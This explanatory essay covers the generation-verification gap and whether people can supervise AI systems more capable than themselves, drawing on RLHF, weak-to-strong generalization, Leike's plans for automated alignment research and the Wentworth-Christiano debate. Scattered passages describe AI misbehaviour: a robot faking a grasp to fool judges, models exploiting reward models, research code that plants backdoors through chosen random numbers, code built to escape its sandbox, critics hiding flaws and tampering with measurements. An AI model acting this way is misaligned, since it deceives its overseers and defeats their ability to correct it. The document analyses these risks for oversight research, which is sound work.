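# The generation-verification gap and the supervision of AI systems more capable than people

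## What supervising a more capable AI system requires

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. It matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers train these systems largely on people's judgements of their work, and on some tasks the systems already approach or outperform the people judging them. Researchers who think alignment is tractable often argue that, because of the gap, a person who can tell good work from bad without being able to do the work could keep supervising a system that outperforms them. Sceptics answer that the gap closes, or reverses, on the tasks where supervision would matter most. Others think the answer depends on the task. The *producer* is the person or AI system that makes an output, such as a proof, program or plan, and the *judge* is the person or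 system that decides whether the output is good.

### How human judgement enters training

A language model trained only to predict internet text does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that mostly does, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model whose score for an output predicts how well a contractor would like it. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error,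 to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model judged the outputs in place of the contractors.

Demonstrations and comparisons draw on different abilities. A demonstrator can only show what they know how to do, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that feedback of this kind typically does not take a system far beyond human performance. Comparing two attempts takes less skill. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as moving a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one,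 which took them three to five seconds. To turn these choices into scores, the researchers assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the difference between the clips' rewards:

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the rewards that the reward model gives to the moments of each clip. If the sums are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one sum is a point higher, that clip's chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

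The method can teach a model a lot from a small amount of human judgement. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's account of the same work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the resulting backflip was clumsier. With InstructGPT, contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The training had aimed at that same preference, but InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a separate benchmark.

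### Why judgement seems to set a ceiling

One reason a reward model's scores can differ from real quality is that the reward model may not match the judge. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how too much reinforcement learning can produce nonsense that still scores highly, since the reward model assigns a value to any string of words, sensible or not. To counter this, developers penalise the system being trained for drifting far from where it started. They also collect fresh comparisons as training goes on, which Christiano and colleagues found stops the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

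The judge's preferences may also fail to match the truth, and more comparisons from the same judge do not fix that. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, leaving aside the allowance for random slips. If judges pick the right answer 60% of the time, the formula puts its score ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Training then pushes towards the right answer, and the judges' individual mistakes average out. If the wrong answer reads more fluently and judges pick it 60% of the time, it leads by the same amount. Training then pushes towards the error, and more comparisons only measure the bias more precisely. If judges cannot see any difference, they split evenly, the scores come out equal, and training pushes the model neither way. In its simplest form, the ceiling worry is that the model learns what the judge approves, so training leaves errors the judge cannot see uncorrected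 and increases those the judge finds attractive.

People have already seen AI systems tilt towards attractive errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even where these qualities make them less vigilant. In 2017, an OpenAI robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping, and the people judging the video approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth, but only after someone had noticed the trick.

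*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts failures of human evaluation by whether better RLHF could fix them. It classes carelessness and incomplete information as tractable, since evaluators can be paid properly and shown more. It calls two other problems fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method other than RLHF. The first is that people judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time. The second is that people can be misled, so a system can exploit the difference between what is good and what they rate as good. As evidence for the first, the paper cites an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which judges with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

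Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, showed the limit of human supervision as a graph with two lines. The difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge does not. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman and people could still read and understand their outputs.

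The limits of human judgment could reduce an AI system's capability as well as its safety, though safety discussions mention the effect on capability less often. A judge who does not understand a good output may mark it down. *Deep Learning for Physicists* raises this concern about very large models, whose labellers may discourage creative or novel outputs they don't understand. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to care about the problem.

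A model can outperform the supervisor that trains it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, tested this by fine-tuning strong models on labels from a much weaker model, which stood in for the human judge. The strong models consistently did better than their supervisor. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language-processing tasks. This is presumably because the strong model already has much of the ability and the labels only need to draw it out. But plain fine-tuning left the strong models far short of what they could do. The experiment was also easier than RLHF in one respect, because GPT-4 was trained to match a fixed set of labels rather than to produce answers the weak model would rate highly.

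In much recent training, people also no longer judge each answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that replace them. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, a language model grades an essay against a written rubric, and some methods reward a model for agreement among its own answers. People usually still supply the reference answers, tests or criteria beforehand. Where no exact check exists, as in creative writing or long tasks with many steps, Yang and colleagues describe the scores as proxies for what people want, and they expect the feedback to become easier to exploit as it rests on less independent evidence. People who write rubrics have blind spots too. The other way to extend what people can supervise is to give human judges AI help, which researchers call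 *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

### The reply, and four things it can mean

The usual reply to the worry about a ceiling on supervision is that judges need not be able to do the work themselves. Solving a sudoku means filling a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9, and a hard one can be beyond most people. Checking a finished grid only takes reading 27 groups of nine digits and confirming that the solver left the printed digits alone. A patient child can do this without being able to solve the puzzle or trusting whoever did. *The P vs NP problem*, an introduction to the open question in computer science that formalizes this contrast, starts with the same example, as does Jason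 Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* (2025). In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike says the contrast is very general and extends to alignment research, and gives it as one of his main reasons for optimism. On this view, there is a ceiling, but it is well above what people can do themselves and may be high enough for them to supervise more capable AI systems.

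"Judging is easier than producing" can mean several things, and all of them are true of sudoku. Leike, Krueger and colleagues made it a working assumption in 2018, but left open whether "easier" meant less labour, less effort, fewer insights or something closer to computational complexity.

One claim is that judging work takes less time, money or computation than producing it. John D. Cook, a mathematician and consultant, gives a clear example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Nobody can in practice recover two 1000-digit primes from their product, yet anyone can check a proposed pair in a split second. Among people the saving is usually more modest. An engineer who could write a program in a day may be able to review it in an hour, and so can supervise several times more code than they could write. This doesn't establish whether the engineer could review a program they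 could never have written. Cook adds that showing a solution exists is typically easier than showing that none does, because it is hard to know when one has looked long enough. A reviewer who wants to show that a program has no hidden flaws has the harder of these tasks.

A different claim is that a person can judge harder work than they can produce. This is the most natural reading of the 2018 assumption, though Leike and colleagues conceded exceptions. For example, judging a yes-or-no answer is as hard as answering the question, but they thought judging was easier than producing if the answer had to include an explanation.

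*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) calls judging easy when it is easier than solving the problem itself. This definition guards against the claim that judging is easy in absolute terms, which people slip into without noticing. A proof that took ten years to find and takes a specialist six months to check meets the definition, even though checking it is hard.

Supervising a more capable AI system requires that a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger producer's work. This is not guaranteed by people's ability to judge work with less effort than it takes to produce, or to judge harder work than they can produce themselves. Suppose, as a simplification, that all tasks fall on one scale of difficulty, and that a person can do tasks up to level 5 and judge them up to level 7. That person can judge an AI system working at level 6 but not one working at level 9, even though the gap between what the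 person can do and what they can judge is the same in both cases. The size of the gap therefore matters. Leike's optimistic essay claims an advantage for people with AI assistance over AI producers that are "similarly smart", which leaves open whether the advantage extends to much smarter ones.

The judgements must also be reliable enough to train on. They need not be perfect, because training tolerates some random error, as the 10% allowance of Christiano and colleagues shows, but consistent errors do not average out. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some of a weak supervisor's labels harm the stronger model. They got better results by training the strong model on its own answers to questions that a classifier predicted it could handle, and using the weak labels only for the rest. Training also creates *optimisation pressure* towards whatever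 the judge approves, including errors the judge misses. A judge's record on ordinary work may therefore overstate how reliable they are on outputs that training has shaped to win their approval.

### The same phrase with nearly the opposite meaning

Papers on machine learning also use "generation-verification gap" for a shortfall in judging. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, have a language model answer each question many times and use other models to pick one of the answers. They define the gap as

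$$\text{gap} = \text{Pass@}K - \text{success rate}$$

where Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of $K$ answers is right, and the success rate is the share for which the picked answer is right. If a model produces a right answer somewhere among its attempts on 90 questions out of 100, and the selection finds one on 70, the gap is 20 points. In alignment debates a wide gap is good news, because it means that judging is easy. Here it is bad news, and the researchers want to close it.

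"Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers" defines the gap as the difference between how often at least one of a model's answers is right and how often the selected answer is right. The gap can never fall below zero, because no one can select a right answer that the model did not generate, and any imperfect selection leaves it above zero. Despite its name, the gap therefore does not show that judging is harder than producing. The paper's system, Weaver, weights the scores of many imperfect graders by their estimated accuracy. It did 14.5% better than taking the first answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, but still missed some right answers.

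## The case that judging is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, Leike argues that people can align a system far more capable than they are without working out how to do it themselves. They only have to build an AI system that does alignment research better than they can, align it well enough for that one job, and judge its work. Because judging research is easier than doing it, he argues, they would get more research done in the same time, and the resulting methods would help them align the next system.

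### What the plan asks of the judges

Leike calls this system a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of something that is already useful. Researchers now usually call it an *automated alignment researcher*. Limiting the goal makes supervision easier. The system does not have to be fully aligned, because researchers can mistrust it and throw away any result they cannot rigorously evaluate. It needs no internet connection and no goals that stretch over months. It can also have a high *alignment tax*, which is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. A chatbot with a high tax loses customers to its rivals, but a research system inside a laboratory only has to be useful to the people there.

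In July 2023 Leike told Daniel Filan, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which could multiply its output by a hundred or a thousand. If people spend one hour judging for every hundred hours of work the system takes over, output can grow at most a hundredfold, however fast the system runs. So the plan needs judging to take much less time than producing. The judgements must also be right, and Leike asks for closer scrutiny of this research than of other work, because a misaligned system could gain power through research that shapes the next AI system.

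Scalable oversight is meant to keep the plan working as the research gets harder. An assistant that points out flaws in work has an easier task than the system that produced it, so it should be easier to align. A person with the assistant can then supervise the training of a better assistant, and so on. Leike calls this repeated version *recursive reward modeling*. He expects it to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not forever.

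### The evidence from ordinary life

Leike's evidence that judging is easier comes from very different fields, and "easier" means different things in them. For formal problems, it means that checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, no method can find solutions as quickly as a computer can check them. Leike adds that with known methods, finding solutions also takes longer in practice, for example when a program searches for a proof.

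Sport offers evidence that people can judge performances they couldn't match. A game worth watching has to be hard to play well, or nobody would stand out, but most of the audience must be able to see who is winning and which moves are impressive. Millions of people who could never play professional football can follow a match. But spectators have help from the rules, which settle who won, and from the score or the pieces left on a chessboard, which give a running estimate. Leike concedes that judging a chess position well can be difficult. Someone watching two chess programs play can see which one won without being able to tell whether a quiet move halfway through was good.

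Smartphone buyers also judge the work of engineers more skilled than they are, yet comparing two phones is far easier than building a better one. This holds for vague qualities, such as how pleasant the phone is to hold, as well as for the amount of memory. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits their makers claim or contain less of the active ingredient than the label states. A buyer would need a laboratory to find out. Where buyers can't judge and governments regulate little, poor products often flood the market. A week of using a phone reveals most of its faults, while a person can take a useless supplement for years without learning that it doesn't work.

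Leike's point about jobs mainly concerns time, since an employer can't spend as many hours evaluating employees as the employees spend working. If these shorter evaluations carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped evaluations should outcompete those that did them. This is a good argument that managers judge better than chance, but it doesn't show how much better, and Leike doesn't claim that companies get a perfect signal.

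Defenders of the argument extend it to delegation in general. People who know nothing about compressors buy air conditioners that cool their homes, and people who can't wire a house hire electricians. Modern economies depend on such arrangements, so it would be strange if people could hardly ever tell good work from bad outside their own trade. Yet an electrician's customers rely on much more than their own inspection of the wiring. They can see whether the lights come on, read other customers' reviews, and sue if the work is careless, and an inspector may visit. Developers can likewise run an AI system's program before committing to its design, or ask a different model for a second opinion. But a lawsuit does not deter a model, and a second opinion is worth less if it comes from a copy of the system that did the work.

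Leike's closest comparison is academic research. He concedes that research is notoriously difficult to evaluate, but points out that reviewers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, agree on most decisions after spending about a hundredth of the hours that went into a paper. This is evidence that judging takes less time than producing, but because the reviewers write such papers themselves, it provides little evidence about judges who are less able than the producer.

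### If nobody could judge alignment research

Leike then argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, because nobody else could tell whether the solution worked. Every developer of highly capable AI would have to solve alignment separately. So if people can't judge alignment research, leaving the work to people would not avoid the problem.

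The argument works well against someone who claims that alignment research is impossible to judge. It is weaker against a more moderate sceptic, who thinks that people can judge each other's work but not an AI system's. Human researchers mostly make mistakes that other humans also make and have learnt to look for. They can explain their reasoning at a pace their colleagues can follow, and nobody has trained them on millions of examples to win a reviewer's approval. It might also be true that people cannot judge alignment research. Leike has shown that this would be bad news, which is a reason to hope that they can but not evidence that they can.

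### How much a good judge adds

A judge who can't produce any right answers can still make a weak producer much more useful. Suppose a producer is right 10% of the time, and a judge is 95% accurate either way, meaning that the judge accepts 95% of right outputs and rejects 95% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are right and the judge accepts 95 of them. The other 900 are wrong and the judge accepts 45 of those by mistake. The judge therefore accepts 140 outputs, of which 95, or about 68%, are right. In general, if the producer is right with probability $p$ and the judge is accurate with probability $a$,

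$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are right} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

This illustrates the optimists' case. By reading about seven outputs for each one accepted, the judge gets mostly correct outputs from a source that is usually wrong. When the producer is an AI system, more attempts require few resources, so the judge's time is the main constraint.

By the same formula, if the problems get harder and the producer is right only 1% of the time, the share of accepted outputs that are right falls to 16%, even though the judge is as accurate as before. Once the producer is right less than 5% of the time, most of what this judge accepts is wrong. So judges have to become more accurate on harder problems just to maintain the quality of accepted work, but people usually become less accurate.

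Adding a second judge with the same accuracy, and accepting only what both approve, raises the share of accepted outputs that are right from 68% to about 98% if the two judges make their mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, the share stays at 68%. Training can also make the producer's errors harder to spot. If the judge comes to accept half of the wrong outputs instead of 5%, only 17% of accepted outputs are right, even if the judge still accepts right ones as often as before. The case for judging therefore depends on how often the judge accepts wrong work, and the everyday examples are little evidence of how that rate changes when a capable producer has learnt what the judge likes.

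### The exceptions Leike concedes

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also lists cases where judging is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell from the encrypted data alone that it contains a dog. If the producer hands over the key, the judge can decrypt the file and see the dog. The key is a *witness*, extra information that lets a weak checker confirm a claim quickly. A producer that wants the judge to see the truth can often supply a witness. The difficult cases are those where the producer has no witness or wants to hide the truth.

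Leike therefore treats adversarial work, meaning work built to fool the judge, as an important caveat. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human still have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. An AI system doing alignment research could write training code that plants a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, just by controlling the random numbers the code uses. A reviewer who did not know this trick would miss the backdoor. Leike thinks adversarial work may still be easier to judge than to produce, but he does not claim to know.

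Leike also leaves open how much easier judging is than producing when judges can't test the work. Programmers normally find out whether code works by running it. But if the code may contain something designed to break out of its secure environment, a reviewer has to understand it before running it. Leike suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He mentions Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way.

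*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar worry about the whole plan to automate alignment research. If alignment research has few tasks whose results researchers can safely observe, AI systems may learn to do it more slowly than they learn to make AI more capable. Researchers can find out whether a new method makes a model better at mathematics by training the model and giving it a test, but they can't safely let a powerful system try to seize control to find out whether a method would stop it.

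Waiting for results is also risky because a system rewarded for measured results has a reason to tamper with the measurements. Judges can avoid this by evaluating proposed actions before they are carried out, but they will then turn down good proposals they don't understand. Developers can combine the two methods, and can rely more on results as long as systems are too weak to tamper successfully.

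The remaining exception concerns knowledge that a system cannot explain. Leike considers an AI system that predicts in detail how drugs affect the body but can't give its reasons. If it designed a drug that works, its supervisors would still need human trials to find out whether the drug was safe, and those trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear. Even a person helped by an equally capable assistant would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the system is at designing them.

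Leike's answer is to reject work that comes without evidence. If a program relies on a system's unexplained prediction that some number is prime, an assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the researchers discard the program whether or not the prediction was right. The theory of debate covers a related difficulty, in which a dishonest system hides the flaw in a long argument. Rejecting unsupported work is safe as long as the judges notice that evidence is missing, but it also discards good work. Leike thinks alignment research can accept this loss. It might be harder to accept in medicine, where patients would go without drugs that the system correctly predicts will work.

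### From judging work to judging values

Some optimists extend the argument from judging work to judging what is good. A common fear about advanced AI is that its capabilities will *generalise* further than its alignment, so that in situations unlike its training it would remain competent but stop behaving well. An opposing argument from 2024 is that alignment should generalise further, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. For instance, most people know they don't want a new plague, even though they have no idea how to make one.

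The argument that judging is easier than producing rests on five reasons. Developers often build a reward model by adding one small layer to a language model, which suggests that judging takes little extra learning. A judge who is uncertain can assume the worst and usually lose little, while someone who has to act must decide how much to explore. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, years before they can reliably get it.

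The point about reward models is the most concrete, but it does not show that a judge with less knowledge than the producer would do well. The small layer works because it draws on everything the large model beneath it has learnt, including what people write about their values, so judging requires only a small addition once the knowledge is there. The argument's defenders also accept that a system much larger than its reward model may learn to exploit it.

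Critics have mostly disputed the inference that what holds for proofs also holds for values. A proof checker applies fixed rules, and anyone who runs it gets the same answer. No such checker exists for moral philosophy, economic policy or law, and it is much harder to confirm that a new law will do more good than harm than to check a proof. People may also overestimate how common quick checks are, because the problems on which they have made progress tend to be the ones they can check.

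The example of the law shows that the two sides are talking about different things. Judging an outcome that has already happened is easier than predicting whether an action will lead to a good one. Suppose an AI system hands over a million lines of code and promises that running it will produce a cure for cancer and do no damage. Everyone agrees that a cure would be good, but nobody can tell from that whether to run the code. Defenders are right that people are much better at criticising outcomes than at achieving them, as the struggles of social reformers show, but this concerns outcomes people can see.

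Steps that happen inside the AI system cause a different difficulty. A system can know what people value without being motivated by it. If it keeps learning by itself, it may also come up with options that nobody has thought of and that people have no words for. People can judge such an option only after the system has explained it, and the system decides which facts and comparisons are relevant. If only the system understands the option, its explanation largely determines the verdict, even though people are judging by their own values. In the optimists' favour, people today mostly work alongside AI and understand roughly what it is doing, so they can update their opinions as new options appear. The disagreement is about whether this will last.

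### How Leike's view has changed

Since 2022 Leike has become more optimistic about alignment and more specific about what people can judge. In the 2022 post he wanted researchers to evaluate everything, if necessary with AI help at each stage, and to avoid relying on a model to generalise from tasks they had checked to tasks they had not. Without evaluation, he wrote, they would be "flying blind". In July 2023 he told Filan that he hoped, among other methods, to supervise a model on easy problems and use what it learnt to cross-check its answers on hard ones. In December 2023 he published a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, about combining this approach with scalable oversight.

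He still held that alignment research is "fundamentally easier to evaluate" than to do, though he added that evaluating it is not easy. He took experts' disagreement about what good alignment research looks like as evidence that the problem is hard. The disagreement also meant that he could not simply pay experts to label examples, since they might be wrong. In a preliminary experiment, his team had asked people who could not program to use an AI assistant to find problems in code, and the participants did not know what questions to ask. An assistant seems to be of limited help to someone who knows too little about the subject.

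Filan also raised the problem that people who train an assistant by rewarding criticism they find convincing may get an assistant whose criticism only sounds good, and then use it to train the next one. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the method of supervision caught it. That would be useful evidence, although a method that catches deliberately trained deception may still miss deception that arises in some other way.

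Around the same time, Leike claimed in his talk on supervising hard tasks that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. His later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shifts the emphasis to tasks where nobody has access to the right answer and researchers have only substitutes for it. One of his examples is deciding whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. For now, he says, developers can pay people to answer such questions, but eventually they won't be able to.

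In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he was more optimistic than he had ever been, largely because newer models behaved better in tests and had taken over a large part of the research work at Anthropic. But his team had made little progress on judging hard *fuzzy tasks*, which are tasks without clear success criteria, despite spending much of 2025 on scalable oversight for them. The team did not know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels did not benefit from reasoning, so there was little for their methods to improve.

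Leike offers two ways round this. One is to give AI systems research problems where progress can be measured with a number. For weak-to-strong generalisation, that number is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability that training closes. The other is to make up for poor *research taste*, the sense of which questions and results matter, with quantity. A system could try many ideas, including ones a person with good taste would have skipped, then filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. He also points out that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment research is their own field. He argues that if people could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, such a researcher could too.

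The 2022 version required an automated researcher that could make more alignment progress than people can. The 2026 version requires one that is as good as people and trustworthy enough that they can leave harder problems to it. This is a weaker requirement than supervising a system that outperforms its judges, but most of the difficulty then moves to deciding when to trust the researcher.

Repeating experiments helps less if the experiments were poorly chosen. A reader who commented on the post argued that all research involves fuzzy judgement, even tasks that look clear-cut. A system that writes a new program decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and it makes too many such decisions for people to check them all. Systems that are copies of one another are also likely to make the same poor choices, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among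 independent scientists.

Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. In January he had described decisions based on taste as a very small part of the time his team spends on research. These claims are compatible, because engineering can take up most of the hours even if judging whether a result matters depends on taste. Anthropic had therefore set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight. If they succeeded, he wrote, they could move on to fuzzier problems for which people can provide only weak supervision. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), published the following month, warns that the mistakes left in such work would be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

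## The case that the gap fails where it is needed

Critics of the optimistic argument accept that people can judge many things they could not make, but think these examples are a biased sample, because people mostly delegate work that is easy to judge and mostly reason about problems whose solutions are easy to judge. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this case in a short 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The belief that judging is easier often comes from thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Wentworth argues that NP supports only the claim that judging is easier than producing among problems that are easy to judge, which he calls "a less impressive claim".

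### A program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of deciding whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If someone had such a procedure, they could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't settle the question either, because a program that is still going after a week might stop the next day.

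In this example "easier" refers to what is possible at all, even with unlimited time and computing power. Rice's theorem, which Leike mentions among his caveats, extends the result well beyond halting. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the theorem to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 and disputes a paper that drew conclusions about AI from it.

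Several readers objected that Wentworth's comparison is unfair because the producer can pick one simple program, while the judge has to handle every program anyone could write. A judge given only the "hello" program can see that it halts, because any program that has no loops and never calls itself does. To make the tasks symmetrical, the producer would have to list all the programs that halt, which is also impossible.

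Another reader's example avoids this problem. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and know that the product has exactly two prime factors, but a judge who sees only the product has to factor it to check. As with Leike's encrypted picture of a dog, the difficulty disappears if the producer supplies a witness, in this case the primes, but a misaligned AI system might have reasons to withhold it.

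### Sending it back

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, replied in the comments. He thinks most people's intuition about the gap comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, for instance, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases can be hard to judge, which is also true of piles of sand. If someone who must make a pile more than six inches tall delivers one of 6.0000001 inches, the judge needs very precise instruments and a philosophical view about what "tall" means. But the person could have made a pile of twelve inches, so the judge can simply ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the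 standard axioms of arithmetic, which halts only if there is one. The judge can reject that program and ask for another.

This reply makes the judge's task much easier. The judge no longer has to classify every output correctly and can reject whatever is unclear, though this loses some good work. But it helps only with outputs that the judge recognises as unclear, because a judge won't reject an output that they wrongly feel sure about. Wentworth answered that a judge needs a method that works on any input, and that an adversary looks for the inputs on which the method fails, including those that fool the person using it.

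Wentworth also argued that verification looks easy in the everyday examples because people tolerate mistakes. Reviewers don't have to catch every problem in a paper. If missing one carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that if making an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

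Whether a meaningful chance is enough depends on what the judgement is for. Christiano's standard suits repeated training. If a judge catches 20% of an AI system's cheating, the other 80% succeeds, but training still discourages cheating on average if the penalty for being caught is more than four times the reward for succeeding. Wentworth's standard suits a single decision that people cannot reverse, because a 20% chance of catching a fatal flaw just before people act on a plan leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

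### A flaw that someone points out

Software security seemed to support the view of Wentworth, who said that writing a secure program is easier than confirming that someone else's program is secure. Christiano agreed that such checking is hard, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he thought AI assistants could find the security holes and people could confirm them, since a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has correctly pointed it out. He invited Wentworth to show him a program with a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

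Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen one is very weak evidence. He suggested looking at obfuscated code contests, in which programmers try to make their programs as hard to understand as possible. He also pointed to jury trials, which he called notoriously unreliable. If juries often go wrong, he argued, there must be cases in which one lawyer points out a real problem in the other's argument and an average person cannot confirm it.

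Neither example is strong. A judge who cannot follow an obfuscated program can reject it. As another commenter noted, jurors may reach the wrong verdict because the court explained the rules badly or because they chose to ignore them. A verdict that conflicts with the facts may still be a reasonable response to what the lawyers said.

Christiano had a better reply to the point about unnoticed examples. People can look for, or try to construct, flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software they can also settle disputes by experiment, since someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system. Before he left the discussion, Christiano also reported looking at entries to the underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code. He thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once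 someone pointed them out. This is the most relevant evidence in the exchange, though it is one person's informal look at tricks that humans devised.

A third commenter raised a different difficulty. Confirming that a flaw exists is usually easy, but before running a powerful system people want to know that no serious flaw remains, and these are different kinds of claim in complexity theory. An assistant can report a problem, people can fix it, and the assistant can look again, but people can't tell from this cycle when to stop. Fixes can also conflict. It is trivial to make a medical test that never misses a disease, or one that never raises a false alarm, but much harder to make one that avoids both errors.

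Optimists can reply that when a good critic finds nothing, that is evidence that the work is sound. Suppose that half of all programs have a serious flaw and an honest critic finds 90% of the flaws. If the critic reports nothing, the chance that the program is flawed falls from 50% to about 9%. But if the critic is misaligned and keeps quiet about the flaws that matter, a report of no flaws is not evidence that the program is free of them. So Christiano's division of labour makes it easier to judge each reported flaw, but people still need a reason to trust the critic when it reports none.

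### Delegation and hidden defects

In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to their views on how easy judging is. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the comments he gave the example of a badly placed chair or screen, which makes people hold their heads at an awkward angle. They adjust without noticing, and their necks become sore much later with no obvious cause. Buyers who do not notice a defect still buy the product, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix it.

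Wentworth's explanation is that buyers do not know what to pay attention to. A person who cannot hack may be able to tell whether a hack works, but a good hacker also cares whether the code is easy to understand and change later, and a novice doesn't think to ask about that. Much of expertise is knowing which questions to ask. Wentworth therefore expects that when people delegate alignment work to AI, the work will be bad in important ways that they overlook, though he put a significant chance on delegation succeeding anyway.

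One of the harder cases in the comments is a company with 100 workers whose expensive, one-off product works only if every worker does their part correctly. When it fails, none of them can tell whether they were at fault. If each worker makes a mistake 1% of the time, the product fails about 63% of the time, and after a failure the chance that any particular worker made a mistake is still only about 1.6%. So even someone who knows the final result perfectly learns very little from it about the quality of one worker's part.

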